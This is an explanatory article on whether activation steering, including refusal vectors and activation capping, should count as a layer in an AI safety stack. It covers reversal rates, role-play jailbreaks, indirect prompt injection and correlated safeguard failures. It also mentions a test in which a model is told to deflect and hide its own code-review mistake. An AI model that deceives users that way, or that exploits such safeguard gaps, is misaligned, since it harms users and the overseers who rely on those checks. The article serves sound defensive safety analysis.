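# Should unreliable activation steering count as an AI safety layer?

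## What is activation steering, and why does it matter whether it is counted?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, processes them in a series of stages, and then predicts the next word. Steering alters some of these numbers, called activations, during processing to make the model more honest, for example, or more likely to refuse a dangerous request. It does this without retraining the model or changing the user's prompt. The technique took its present form in 2023, and several groups have since proposed it as a safeguard.

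Activation steering often works on average, but on some inputs it does nothing or pushes behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended. It may still be worth having alongside other protections, and AI developers seldom rely on just one. It is harder to decide how much safety anyone can justifiably claim from it. Chemical plant engineers face the same question about alarms and relief valves, and they have a well-developed vocabulary for answering it.

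### How steering works

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and each layer of the model adds to these numbers before passing them on. This list is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that steering usually changes. The list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. Steering relies on the observation, described in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that many traits people can name, such as truthfulness, sentiment or refusal, correspond to directions in that space.

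To find such a direction, researchers compare examples that differ in the trait. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used one pair of prompts, such as love and hate, and subtracted the activations for one from the activations for the other. Because two prompts differ in more than the trait of interest, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so the subtraction cancelled most of what they had in common. The mean difference remains a standard choice, though *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) surveys other methods, including some that work on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

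Refusal makes a good example. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, ran them through small chat models and recorded the activations at one layer, at a fixed position after the instruction. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

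When the model later answers a user, the operator adds the vector back at the same layer:

h ← h + m·v

Here h is the activation and m is the multiplier, which sets the strength of the steering. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then v would be (2, 0), and a multiplier of 1.5 would move an activation of (1, 4) to (4, 4). Every later layer then computes from the shifted value. A positive multiplier pushes the model towards refusal, a negative one pushes it towards compliance, and a multiplier of zero leaves it unchanged.

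Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, added such a vector while chat models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. When the user asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. This is strong evidence that the direction, now known as the "refusal direction", is involved in refusal. It is weaker evidence of safety, because a safeguard has to make the model refuse harmful requests that it would otherwise answer, and should preferably let it answer harmless ones.

 

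Researchers have only begun to explain what happens after the vector is added. In the three models that Cheng and colleagues traced, about a tenth of the internal connections from the steered layer onward could reproduce 85% of the effect. The vector mainly changed the content that attention heads carry from token to token. Its effect depended little on changes in which tokens the heads attend to, since freezing all the attention scores reduced steering performance by only 8.83%.

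Steering adds the same vector to activations that differ with every input. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the effect depends on the model's current state and on what the later layers compute from it. This is one reason to expect uneven results, and *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found wide variation between inputs. Increasing the multiplier is not a simple fix, since Panickssery and colleagues found that text quality fell as they increased it.

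### How steering differs from other safeguards

| Safeguard | Where it works | Effect on a harmful request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Standing instructions in the model's input | Makes a harmful answer less likely |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, through further training | Makes a harmful answer less likely |
| Activation steering | Activations during the run | Makes a harmful answer less likely, with adjustable strength |
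| Probe | A small classifier that reads activations | Flags the request or the answer |
| Guard model | A separate model that classifies prompts or responses | Flags the request or the answer, so that the system can block it |
| Output filter | The text that the model has written | Withholds the answer |

System prompts, fine-tuning and steering all act on what the model tends to write, while probes, guard models and output filters classify its inputs, internal activations or outputs. An operator can log a classifier's verdicts and compare them with the truth. With steering, the operator gets only the model's answer, because computing h + m·v doesn't indicate whether the steering worked.

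The same direction can be used for both probing and steering. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that tracks how far a model is operating in its default role as a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *assistant axis* page describes monitoring activity along this direction to detect drift into another character, and separately constraining that activity, a form of steering, to prevent the drift. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) combines probing and steering by using a probe at an early layer to score the prompt and applying the refusal vector at a later layer if the score is high.

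Steering takes less computation than fine-tuning and is easier to undo. Panickssery and colleagues made a steering vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model took ten minutes on two. They also tested steering combined with system prompts. On questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, a favourable system prompt raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. On questions about refusal, adding the vector slightly lowered the average probability of the intended answer, from 0.95 with the prompt alone to 0.92.

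*CounterSteer* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It studies indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. On one open-weight model, steering removed 81% of the successful attacks. With a detector on another model, no attack succeeded in 180 trials, but the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by 42%. On a third model, a prompt-level defence did net harm, introducing ten compromises. Other defences can therefore backfire, as steering can, and a detector with a perfect score may reduce the agent's performance too much to be left running.

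The best argument for using steering is that it may reduce harms that classifiers miss. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, point out that a classifier looking for malicious prompts cannot detect misbehaviour that arises independently of the user's input. In their honesty test, the system prompt told a model that it had made a specific mistake, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review, and instructed it to deflect when the affected user asked. A deflecting answer can look ordinary, which gives an output filter little to detect. At the best layers, steering raised honesty scores to roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, a substantial recovery that still left plenty of dishonesty.

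### Defence in depth and the multiplication argument

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards around a hazard so that one can fail without disaster. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares it with infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together reduce risk substantially. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI developers were adopting this approach, with safeguards in training, in the deployed product and in monitoring afterwards. Together, the safeguards around a deployed model form its stack.

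Suppose a developer has a chat model that, without safeguards, would give some users working instructions for making a nerve agent. A demand is an input on which the model would behave harmfully if no safeguard acted. The developer collects 1,000 demands and finds that an output filter stops 900 of them. The filter's probability of failure on demand, the share of demands it fails to stop, is one in ten. Refusal steering, tested by itself, also stops 900.

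If the two failures are independent, meaning that a miss by the filter does not change the odds of a miss by steering, then steering fails on a tenth of the filter's 100 misses. Ten demands in 1,000 get through. This reasoning is standard in process safety. Teaching slides from Purdue University assume that an accident requires every protection layer to fail, so they multiply the layers' failure probabilities.

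Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much combining independent safeguards can reduce risk. If one safeguard fails one time in a hundred, ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten are still far safer together, because all ten would fail only one time in ten billion. This makes a technique like steering attractive, since even an independent control that failed half the time would halve the risk left by the others.

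The result of that calculation depends entirely on the safeguards failing independently. Dung and Mai add that if the ten safeguards always failed together, the risk would stay at one in ten, as if there were only one. Real stacks can fall between these extremes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks whose joint failure rate was higher than the product of the layers' separate rates.

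*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains of defence in depth that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's value also depends on how it is connected to the others. If steering acts only after a probe fires, the pair fails when either one misses, so two independent 10% failure rates combine to 19%, which is worse than either part alone. An assessor who counted the probe and the steering vector as two layers and multiplied their failure rates would record 1%.

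### Switching steering on and giving it credit

In the earlier example of the developer with 1,000 demands, one assessor assumes that the filter and steering fail independently and records that ten demands will get through. That assessor has given steering credit, meaning a reduction in risk that a safety assessment assigns to a safeguard. Here the credit is a factor of ten. A second assessor leaves steering switched on but records 100, the figure for the filter alone. Steering is a safety layer only in the first assessment, because the second gives it no credit.

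The model and its behaviour are the same in both cases. But if the developer's limit for release is 20 in 1,000, the first assessor approves the model and the second does not. Testing steering and the filter separately cannot settle which assessor is right. If steering does not disturb the filter, the separate tests show only that between 0 and 100 of the 1,000 demands get past both. The number is 0 if steering stops everything the filter misses, and 100 if steering misses the same demands. Testing the two together would give the number for those 1,000 demands, though not necessarily for the demands real users make.

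Process engineers routinely decide separately whether to keep a safeguard and whether to count it. P2SAC, a process-safety centre at Purdue, defines a safeguard broadly, as any device, system or action that interrupts the chain of events or mitigates the consequences. An independent protection layer has to meet more conditions, including independence, reliability, validation and control over later changes. GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs* states that every independent protection layer is a safeguard, but many safeguards are not independent protection layers. Engineers keep an alarm that doesn't qualify, but they leave it out of the risk calculation.

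For example, the consultancy Primatech says that if an operator's error starts an accident, a safeguard that depends on the same operator noticing and responding gets no credit. The operator may well notice, but the assessment cannot rely on it.

AI developers make a comparable calculation, though usually a less numerical one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their published safety frameworks commonly require either an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Developers could include steering in either. For now, the issue is partly about future use, because interpretability techniques, the family closest to steering, had seen little use in production systems when the report appeared.

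Deciding whether to use steering and deciding whether to count it as a safety layer require different evidence because mistakes have different consequences. A developer who switches on useless steering wastes some computation, makes the model's prose duller and causes it to refuse a few harmless questions. An average improvement on a reasonable test, with tolerable side effects, is therefore probably enough to justify trying it. But if an assessor credits steering that turns out to be useless, the model is released with ten times the risk that anyone agreed to, and the developer may have skipped a better safeguard because the estimated risk already looked acceptable.

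Refusing credit to every imperfect safeguard would also be a mistake. Every safeguard in the stack is imperfect, including the output filter, and developers who could never get credit for an improvement would have less reason to make one. Credit can also be partial. An assessor might accept that steering removes a third of the remaining risk but reject the claim that it removes nine-tenths.

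## How much does the effect of steering vary between inputs?

Early studies mostly reported the effect of steering as an average over a test set. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured it on each input separately. On several of the paper's test sets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the inputs. An average can hide this, because large pushes in the right direction on some inputs outweigh smaller pushes in the wrong direction on others.

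### Measuring the effect on a single input

The study used 40 datasets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's personality, opinions and attitudes. One dataset tests for short-sightedness, with questions such as whether the model would rather have $10 now or $100 in a week. For each dataset, Tan and colleagues made a mean-difference steering vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, both small and old by 2026 standards.

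Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. On a two-option question, the gap between two logits shows which way the model leans and how strongly:

d = (logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (logit of the other answer)

Tan and colleagues measured d at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope the steerability. If d rises by 1 each time the multiplier rises by 1, the steerability is 1. A slope of zero means that the vector does nothing, and a negative slope means that it has the reverse of the intended effect.

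For every behaviour tested, the slopes varied widely between inputs, and some were negative. When steering worked well on the typical input, most slopes clustered loosely around one value. When it worked poorly, the inputs more often split into two groups, and in some datasets the vector moved one group the right way and the other the wrong way. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

Part of the variation comes from which letter or word marks the intended answer. The researchers randomised which option was labelled A and which B, but a dataset on corrigibility still steered more easily when the intended answer was B, and one on self-awareness when it was A. On yes-or-no questions, the vectors generally had more effect when the intended answer was Yes. These biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Language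 models also tend to favour particular letters without steering, and developers can correct for that by adjusting the logits. The correction doesn't help here, because it changes the starting value of d but not how far steering shifts it.

Tan and colleagues then reused the vectors with different prompts that told the model to show more or less of the behaviour. Datasets that steered well with the original prompts tended to steer well with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the Llama model and 0.69 for the Qwen model, but steering had a smaller effect on average. Vectors also worked somewhat less well with new prompts that changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. The relationship was weak, but it is a concern for a safeguard, which has to work when the model departs from its usual good behaviour.

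### Why a shift is not a success

A study of steerability counts any movement of d in the right direction as a positive result, but a safeguard has to change what the model does. Suppose a question has one safe and one harmful answer, and the harmful answer's logit is higher by 2. Then d, the safe answer's logit minus the harmful answer's, is −2. With only two options, the model picks the safe answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives the following results.

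| Shift from steering | New value of d | Chance of the safe answer | Answer the model favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2 | 12% | Harmful |
| 3 towards safe | +1 | 73% | Safe |
| 1 towards safe | −1 | 27% | Harmful |
| 1 towards harmful (a reversal) | −3 | 5% | Harmful |

Only the shift of 3 changes the favoured answer. If the model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, as chat products commonly do, it still gives the harmful answer almost three times in four after the shift of 1 and 27% of the time after the shift of 3.

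Averages make this variation harder to see. Suppose that ten questions all start at −2. If steering shifts seven of them by 4 towards safe and three by 1 towards harmful, the average shift is 2.5 and seven answers change. If it shifts all ten by 1.5 towards safe, there are no reversals, but no answers change either. The second vector is perfectly consistent but, at that strength, useless as a safeguard. Efficacy depends on where each input starts and how far it moves, so nobody can calculate it from the average shift or the share of reversals.

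Steering can therefore reverse on a third of questions without making a third of answers harmful. If a question starts at +5, a reversal of 1 changes nothing a user would notice, and if it starts at −2, the model was probably going to give the harmful answer anyway. A reversal does the most damage near the boundary, where it can move a question from +0.5 to −0.5 and cause a failure that would not otherwise have happened.

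### What makes a vector unreliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause. They took 36 of the datasets and the same Llama model, made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Instead of checking for a negative slope, they used a simpler definition and counted an input as reversed if adding the vector at a multiplier of 1 lowered d. About a third of all test inputs were reversed, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

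In Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the average shift on the six datasets where steering worked best was between 2.12 and 3.15, but between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs still moved the wrong way. An average shift of that size would just about change the answer on a question that started at −2. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, around half the inputs moved the wrong way, and the average shift was negative for some ways of making the vector.

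Braun and colleagues trained steering vectors on seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction to show the behaviour, five worked examples, or an answer letter already filled in. No kind of prompt gave clearly better vectors than the others. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test inputs, depending on the kind of prompt.

The geometry of the activations did predict reliability. The steering vector averages one difference per training question, and these differences can point in different directions. Suppose two questions give differences of (5, 0) and (−3, 0). The vector is then (1, 0), and adding it to the second question's activation moves the model away from the answer it is supposed to favour. The two differences also mostly cancel out, so the vector's length is only 1, while their average length is 4. Braun found that individual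 differences were about twice as long as the vector in the datasets that steered best and more than four times as long in those that steered worst. With more dimensions, the differences can diverge without being exact opposites, and in the worst datasets some were at right angles to the vector.

Braun and colleagues measured this agreement as cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Datasets with higher agreement had larger shifts and fewer reversals, as did datasets in which the activations for the two answers formed well-separated groups along the steering vector.

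More data would not have helped much, because with 200 or more training questions, vectors from different random samples of the same dataset were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The average had settled, but on a direction that was wrong for many inputs. Braun concludes that a single fixed direction is too simple to capture some behaviours. This is plausible, though the evidence is a correlation across 36 datasets on one model. Braun also acknowledges that agreement and reliability may both follow from a deeper property of how the model represents the behaviour.

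### Other models and other strengths

Braun tested only one model, Llama 2, from 2023. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of Braun's. Many of the models showed no improvement from steering, and some got worse. However, the study used different methods from Braun's. Two of them, function vectors and task vectors, reuse activations that a model forms while reading worked examples of a task. The third, DoLa, adjusts the model's predictions by contrasting its later layers with its earlier ones, so it is not strictly activation steering. The study makes it less likely that unreliability is specific to Llama 2, but it does not report a reversal rate for anything like a refusal vector.

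The multiplier needs care because changing it can change which task a vector steers a model towards. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions, so that moving further along a direction gives more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, producing only one task at each strength. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

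If an operator finds a refusal vector too weak at a multiplier of 1 and raises the multiplier to 2, the hypothesis predicts that the model will refuse more. Hewitt's result shows that the model could instead do something else entirely. It is less clear how often this happens with ordinary vectors, because Hewitt used an optimisation procedure to find vectors that behave this way, and averaging activations might rarely or never produce one. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is rather unnatural too, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define it. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave just as the hypothesis predicts. For safety purposes, an existence proof is enough to show that operators can't test a vector at one strength and assume that the result holds at another.

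### Activation capping

Adding the same vector to every input is the crudest form of steering. Lu and colleagues tried a more selective one, called activation capping, on their Assistant Axis, which tracks how close a model is to its default role. The method leaves an activation alone if it is already far enough along the axis, and otherwise moves it up to a threshold:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

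Here h is the activation, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the threshold. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum position. Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 3. An activation of (1, 4) has a position of 1, which is 2 below the threshold, so the cap moves it to (3, 4). The cap leaves an activation of (5, 4) unchanged, whereas ordinary steering with a multiplier of 2 would move it to (7, 4).

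Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in a large collection of responses, some in the default role and some in character. They applied it to every token, at eight neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Each told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful, then asked a harmful question from one of 44 categories. The models they studied gave harmful responses to 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions without the character instructions, and to 65.3% to 88.5% with them. Another language model judged the responses, after agreeing with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

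*Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a summary of the research, reports that capping cut harmful responses from 83% to 41% on the Qwen model and from 65% to 33% on the Llama model. These reductions of 51% and 49% fit the "roughly 50%" that Anthropic reports better than the "nearly 60%" in the text of the paper, so one-half is the safer figure. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best, which probably overstates the effect a little. They also replayed several long conversations in which a model had started behaving harmfully, and capping reduced the harmful behaviour in each.

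Capping halved the success rate of strong jailbreaks with almost no loss of usefulness, which is a good result, but the totals don't show what happened to any particular prompt. On the Qwen model, harmful responses fell from 83% of 1,100 (about 913) to 41% (about 451). If capping made no harmless response harmful, it prevented 462 of the 913, for an efficacy of 51%. If it made all 187 originally harmless responses harmful, it must have prevented 649, for an efficacy of 71%. The second case is implausible, but a few dozen such reversals would be consistent with the totals.

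The totals also don't show which prompts still succeed. The remaining 451 might be spread evenly over the 44 categories, or capping might work on nearly all requests about fraud and hardly any about weapons. A developer who worries mainly about weapons would have reason to use capping in the first case but little reason in the second.

### Why repeating the intervention helps so little

A safeguard with a 50% success rate might work half the time on every prompt, or it might work every time on half the prompts and never on the rest. Engineers call the first kind of failure random and the second systematic. For example, a gas alarm with a loose battery connection fails at random, while one that cannot detect carbon monoxide fails systematically, and installing a second alarm of the same model doesn't help.

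Steering is mostly like the second alarm. For a given prompt, the model computes the same activations each time and the operator adds the same vector, so d is the same apart from rounding. The only randomness comes afterwards, when the model samples its tokens. Adding the vector a second time doubles the multiplier, so it doesn't count as a fresh attempt.

How well steering works also seems to depend on the dataset. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that steered poorly on one of their two models tended to steer poorly on the other (rank correlation 0.77), although the models differ in size, design and training data. The vectors Braun made from seven kinds of training prompt often pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities as low as 0.07), but they largely succeeded and failed on the same datasets.

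Repeated attempts help less when steering fails systematically on an input than when it fails at random. If steering worked at random half the time, three attempts would produce at least one safe answer 88% of the time, though something would still have to pick it out. For the reversed question in the table, where each steered attempt has a 5% chance of a safe answer, three attempts produce at least one only 14% of the time, compared with 32% without steering.

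Users can also ask the same question repeatedly. On the question where steering succeeded and the chance of a harmful answer fell to 27%, someone who asks three times has a 61% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If an attacker finds a prompt on which steering fails, steering will keep failing on that prompt, so the attacker can reuse or publish it.

Because steering fails systematically on some types of input, its measured efficacy also depends on the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose steering prevents harm on 95% of prompts of one type and 10% of another. On a test set with 60% of the first type, its efficacy is 61%. If only 10% of real users' prompts are of the first type, its efficacy in use is 18.5%, with the same model and vector. A larger test set with the same mix would make the 61% estimate more precise but no closer to the efficacy in use.

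When steering fails on an input, trying a different vector may help more than trying the same one again. The datasets that were easy to steer were largely the same for all seven of Braun's kinds of vector, but results on individual inputs were much less consistent, and for some pairs the correlation across inputs was negative. A vector made from one kind of prompt might therefore work on some inputs where another fails. This supports trying two vectors separately, but not adding them together, given Hewitt's result with a summed vector.

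### Can developers predict the failures?

Developers can predict to some extent how well steering will work for a behaviour as a whole. Braun's measures of agreement and separation need only the training activations, so a developer can compute them before any steering. If the activation differences for honesty point in many different directions, a mean-difference vector for honesty is probably not worth pursuing, and a more flexible method may be worth trying.

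Predicting which individual inputs will fail is much harder. Even when steering reverses on only 3% of a dataset's inputs, a good score for the dataset doesn't identify those inputs. Braun's agreement measure cannot easily be adapted to test single inputs, because it compares the activations for two known answers, and a user's open request doesn't come with two answers. The other known predictor, the position of the intended answer, applies only when the model chooses between lettered options.

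Activation capping uses a low position on the Assistant Axis as a rough sign of trouble and intervenes only when a model's activations fall below a threshold. Lu and colleagues tested this sign by asking a model to play one of 275 roles and then asking it harmful questions. The correlation between its position after the first exchange and its later rate of harmful responses was between 0.39 and 0.52. Responses near the assistant end of the axis were very rarely harmful. Position was less informative further away. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses. Capping does nothing if a model produces something harmful while its activations stay above the threshold.

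Without a reliable forecast, a developer can still check each intervention while it runs, which requires only recognising a failure and not foreseeing it.

### Do multiple-choice tests reflect written answers?

The reversal rates of Tan and Braun come from multiple-choice questions, in which one token decides the outcome. A chatbot writes hundreds of tokens, and the operator usually applies the vector to each of them. Small shifts may add up over a long answer. The model may also open with a refusal and then supply the requested instructions anyway, which a test of the first token would score as a success.

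It is hard to say whether multiple-choice tests understate or overstate how reliable steering is. Some of the reversals depend on answer letters or on the words Yes and No, which should matter less in free text. But the tests also favour steering by using questions of the same form as those that produced the vectors, and the effect shrank when Tan and colleagues changed the prompts. The reversal rate on questions such as whether a model would prefer 10 dollars now also can't be used to estimate the failure rate on requests for a nerve agent, because the subject matter is so different.

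The capping test is closer to real use because the models wrote full responses to harmful requests. But the judge's verdicts differed from the human's on 8.4% of the sample. At that rate, it would misjudge about 92 of 1,100 responses, which is small compared with the drop of 462 but enough to hide a modest number of reversals. The models were also not the most capable of their time, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen model, so the result may not apply to the systems most people now use.

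In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024), Braun, Tan and four colleagues recommended that researchers publish examples on which their methods fail and measure the side effects. For a safeguard, it would be even more useful to run each harmful prompt several times with steering and several times without, and to publish the results for each prompt. This would directly measure the efficacy and the reversals, and show how many prompts fail every time. Running 1,100 prompts ten times each with steering and ten times without would produce 22,000 responses, far fewer than the 912,000 that Lu and colleagues used to set their threshold.

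## What can a partly effective safeguard add to a stack?

Results for each prompt would also help show how much steering adds to the safeguards around it. With an output filter, for example, this depends on how often steering and the filter fail on the same demands. Separate tests can't settle that, because steering may stop all or none of what the filter misses, as the earlier example of the developer with 1,000 demands showed.

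Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. Aircraft and railway companies had begun running separately written programs side by side, hoping the programs would rarely fail together. Experiments showed that such programs fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The engineers' explanation also applies to AI safeguards, with some changes.

### Calculating the joint miss rate

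Another example with 1,000 demands has a filter that misses 5% of them, or 50, and steering that fails on 50%, or 500. Lu and colleagues' capping results imply an efficacy close to 50% if capping caused no reversals. We assume that either safeguard can prevent the harm alone and, for now, that steering doesn't change how well the filter works.

Let p1 be the filter's miss rate and p2 the share of demands on which steering fails. On each demand, a safeguard scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both safeguards fail, so its average over all demands is the joint miss rate, J. If the failures are independent, J equals p1·p2. J minus p1·p2 is the covariance of the scores, which is positive when the safeguards fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

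The size of a covariance depends on the miss rates, so statisticians usually divide it by the standard deviations of the two scores. The result is the correlation, φ, which can't go below −1 or above 1. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which gives

φ = (J − p1·p2) / √(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

and therefore

J = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same result for two known programs as a product plus a covariance. In the example, the product is 0.025 and the square root is about 0.109, so J = 0.025 + 0.109φ.

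| How the failures fall | φ | Demands that get past both, out of 1,000 | Share of the filter's misses that steering removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering works on everything the filter misses | −0.23 | 0 | 100% |
| The failures are independent | 0 | 25 | 50% |
| Steering fails on everything the filter misses | 0.23 | 50 | 0% |

The filter stops 950 demands and misses 50. Steering stops 500, but it reduces the harm that reaches users only if some of those 500 are among the 50 the filter missed. Even very high efficacy would not guarantee this, because steering that stopped 950 demands would add nothing if the filter stopped the same 950. The two safeguards together would stop all 1,000 demands if steering stopped only the 50 that the filter missed.

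A correlation of 0.23 sounds weak, yet here it means that steering is useless. φ can reach 1 only if two safeguards fail on exactly the same demands, which is impossible when one fails on 50 and the other on 500. Even if steering fails on all 50 of the filter's misses, it also fails on 450 demands that the filter stops, and these pull the correlation down. When p1 is smaller than p2, the highest possible value is

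√(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

or 0.229 in this case. A better filter lowers the limit further. If the filter missed only 1% of demands, φ could not exceed 0.10, and a developer who reported a correlation of 0.1 as near-independence would be describing complete overlap.

A simpler figure to report is how often steering fails on the demands that the filter misses, which is J/p1. However good the filter is, this rate is 50% if the failures are independent and 100% if steering adds nothing.

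### How difficulty makes safeguards fail together

Two safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts and neither affects the other. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 demands are hard, perhaps because the user has disguised the request, and that both safeguards do worse on them. Suppose also that the two safeguards fail independently within each group, easy or hard.

| Demands | Filter misses | Steering fails on | Both fail |
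| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 easy | 9 (1%) | 405 (45%) | 4 |
| 100 hard | 41 (41%) | 95 (95%) | 39 |
| All 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 500 (50%) | 43 |

The overall miss rates are still 5% and 50%, but the joint miss rate is 4.3%. Steering catches 7 of the filter's 50 misses, or 14%, whereas it would catch half if the two failed independently. It catches so few because most of the filter's misses are hard demands, on which steering nearly always fails. Hard demands make up only a tenth of all demands but 41 of the filter's 50 misses.

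Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general version of this argument at NASA. They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and the system uses the majority's answer. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of these programs that fail on it, which Littlewood and colleagues call the difficulty of x. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

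J = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The first term is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so the actual rate is at least that high, and the two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. The difference arises because the coins share the same condition, not because one influences the other.

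A difference of one percentage point can have a large effect when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs then cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000.

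A developer could use the same idea to get a better estimate than multiplying the miss rates gives. Separate tests of the filter and steering, broken down by type of demand, would be enough to calculate the 4.3% in the example. That figure is still likely to be too low, because demands within a group also vary in difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues split the covariance into a part from differences between groups and a part from shared failures within them, and they expect the second part to be positive in most cases. They therefore suggest that regulators treat the calculation by group as the lowest joint miss rate a developer may claim. In the example, that limit is 4.3%, and the true rate may be anywhere up to 5%.

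### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the best-known test of independence, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, already tested on several million cases.

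Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that revisits the data, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if the failures had been independent. They did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

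A program's failure rate can be a misleading guide to its value as a backup. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and one from Irvine failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about 0.3 on average. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on, so it would have been worthless as a backup. The least reliable program in the experiment, also from Irvine, failed on 9,656 inputs but on only 36 of those 323. Given some way to recognise the right answer, it would have corrected 89% of the Virginia program's failures, although it failed ten times as often as the first Irvine program.

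Some shared failures came from programmers making the same mistake. Four of the 27, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. But Knight and Leveson later explained that many shared failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. So it is worth checking whether a filter and a steering vector have components in common, but this check can't rule out shared failures.

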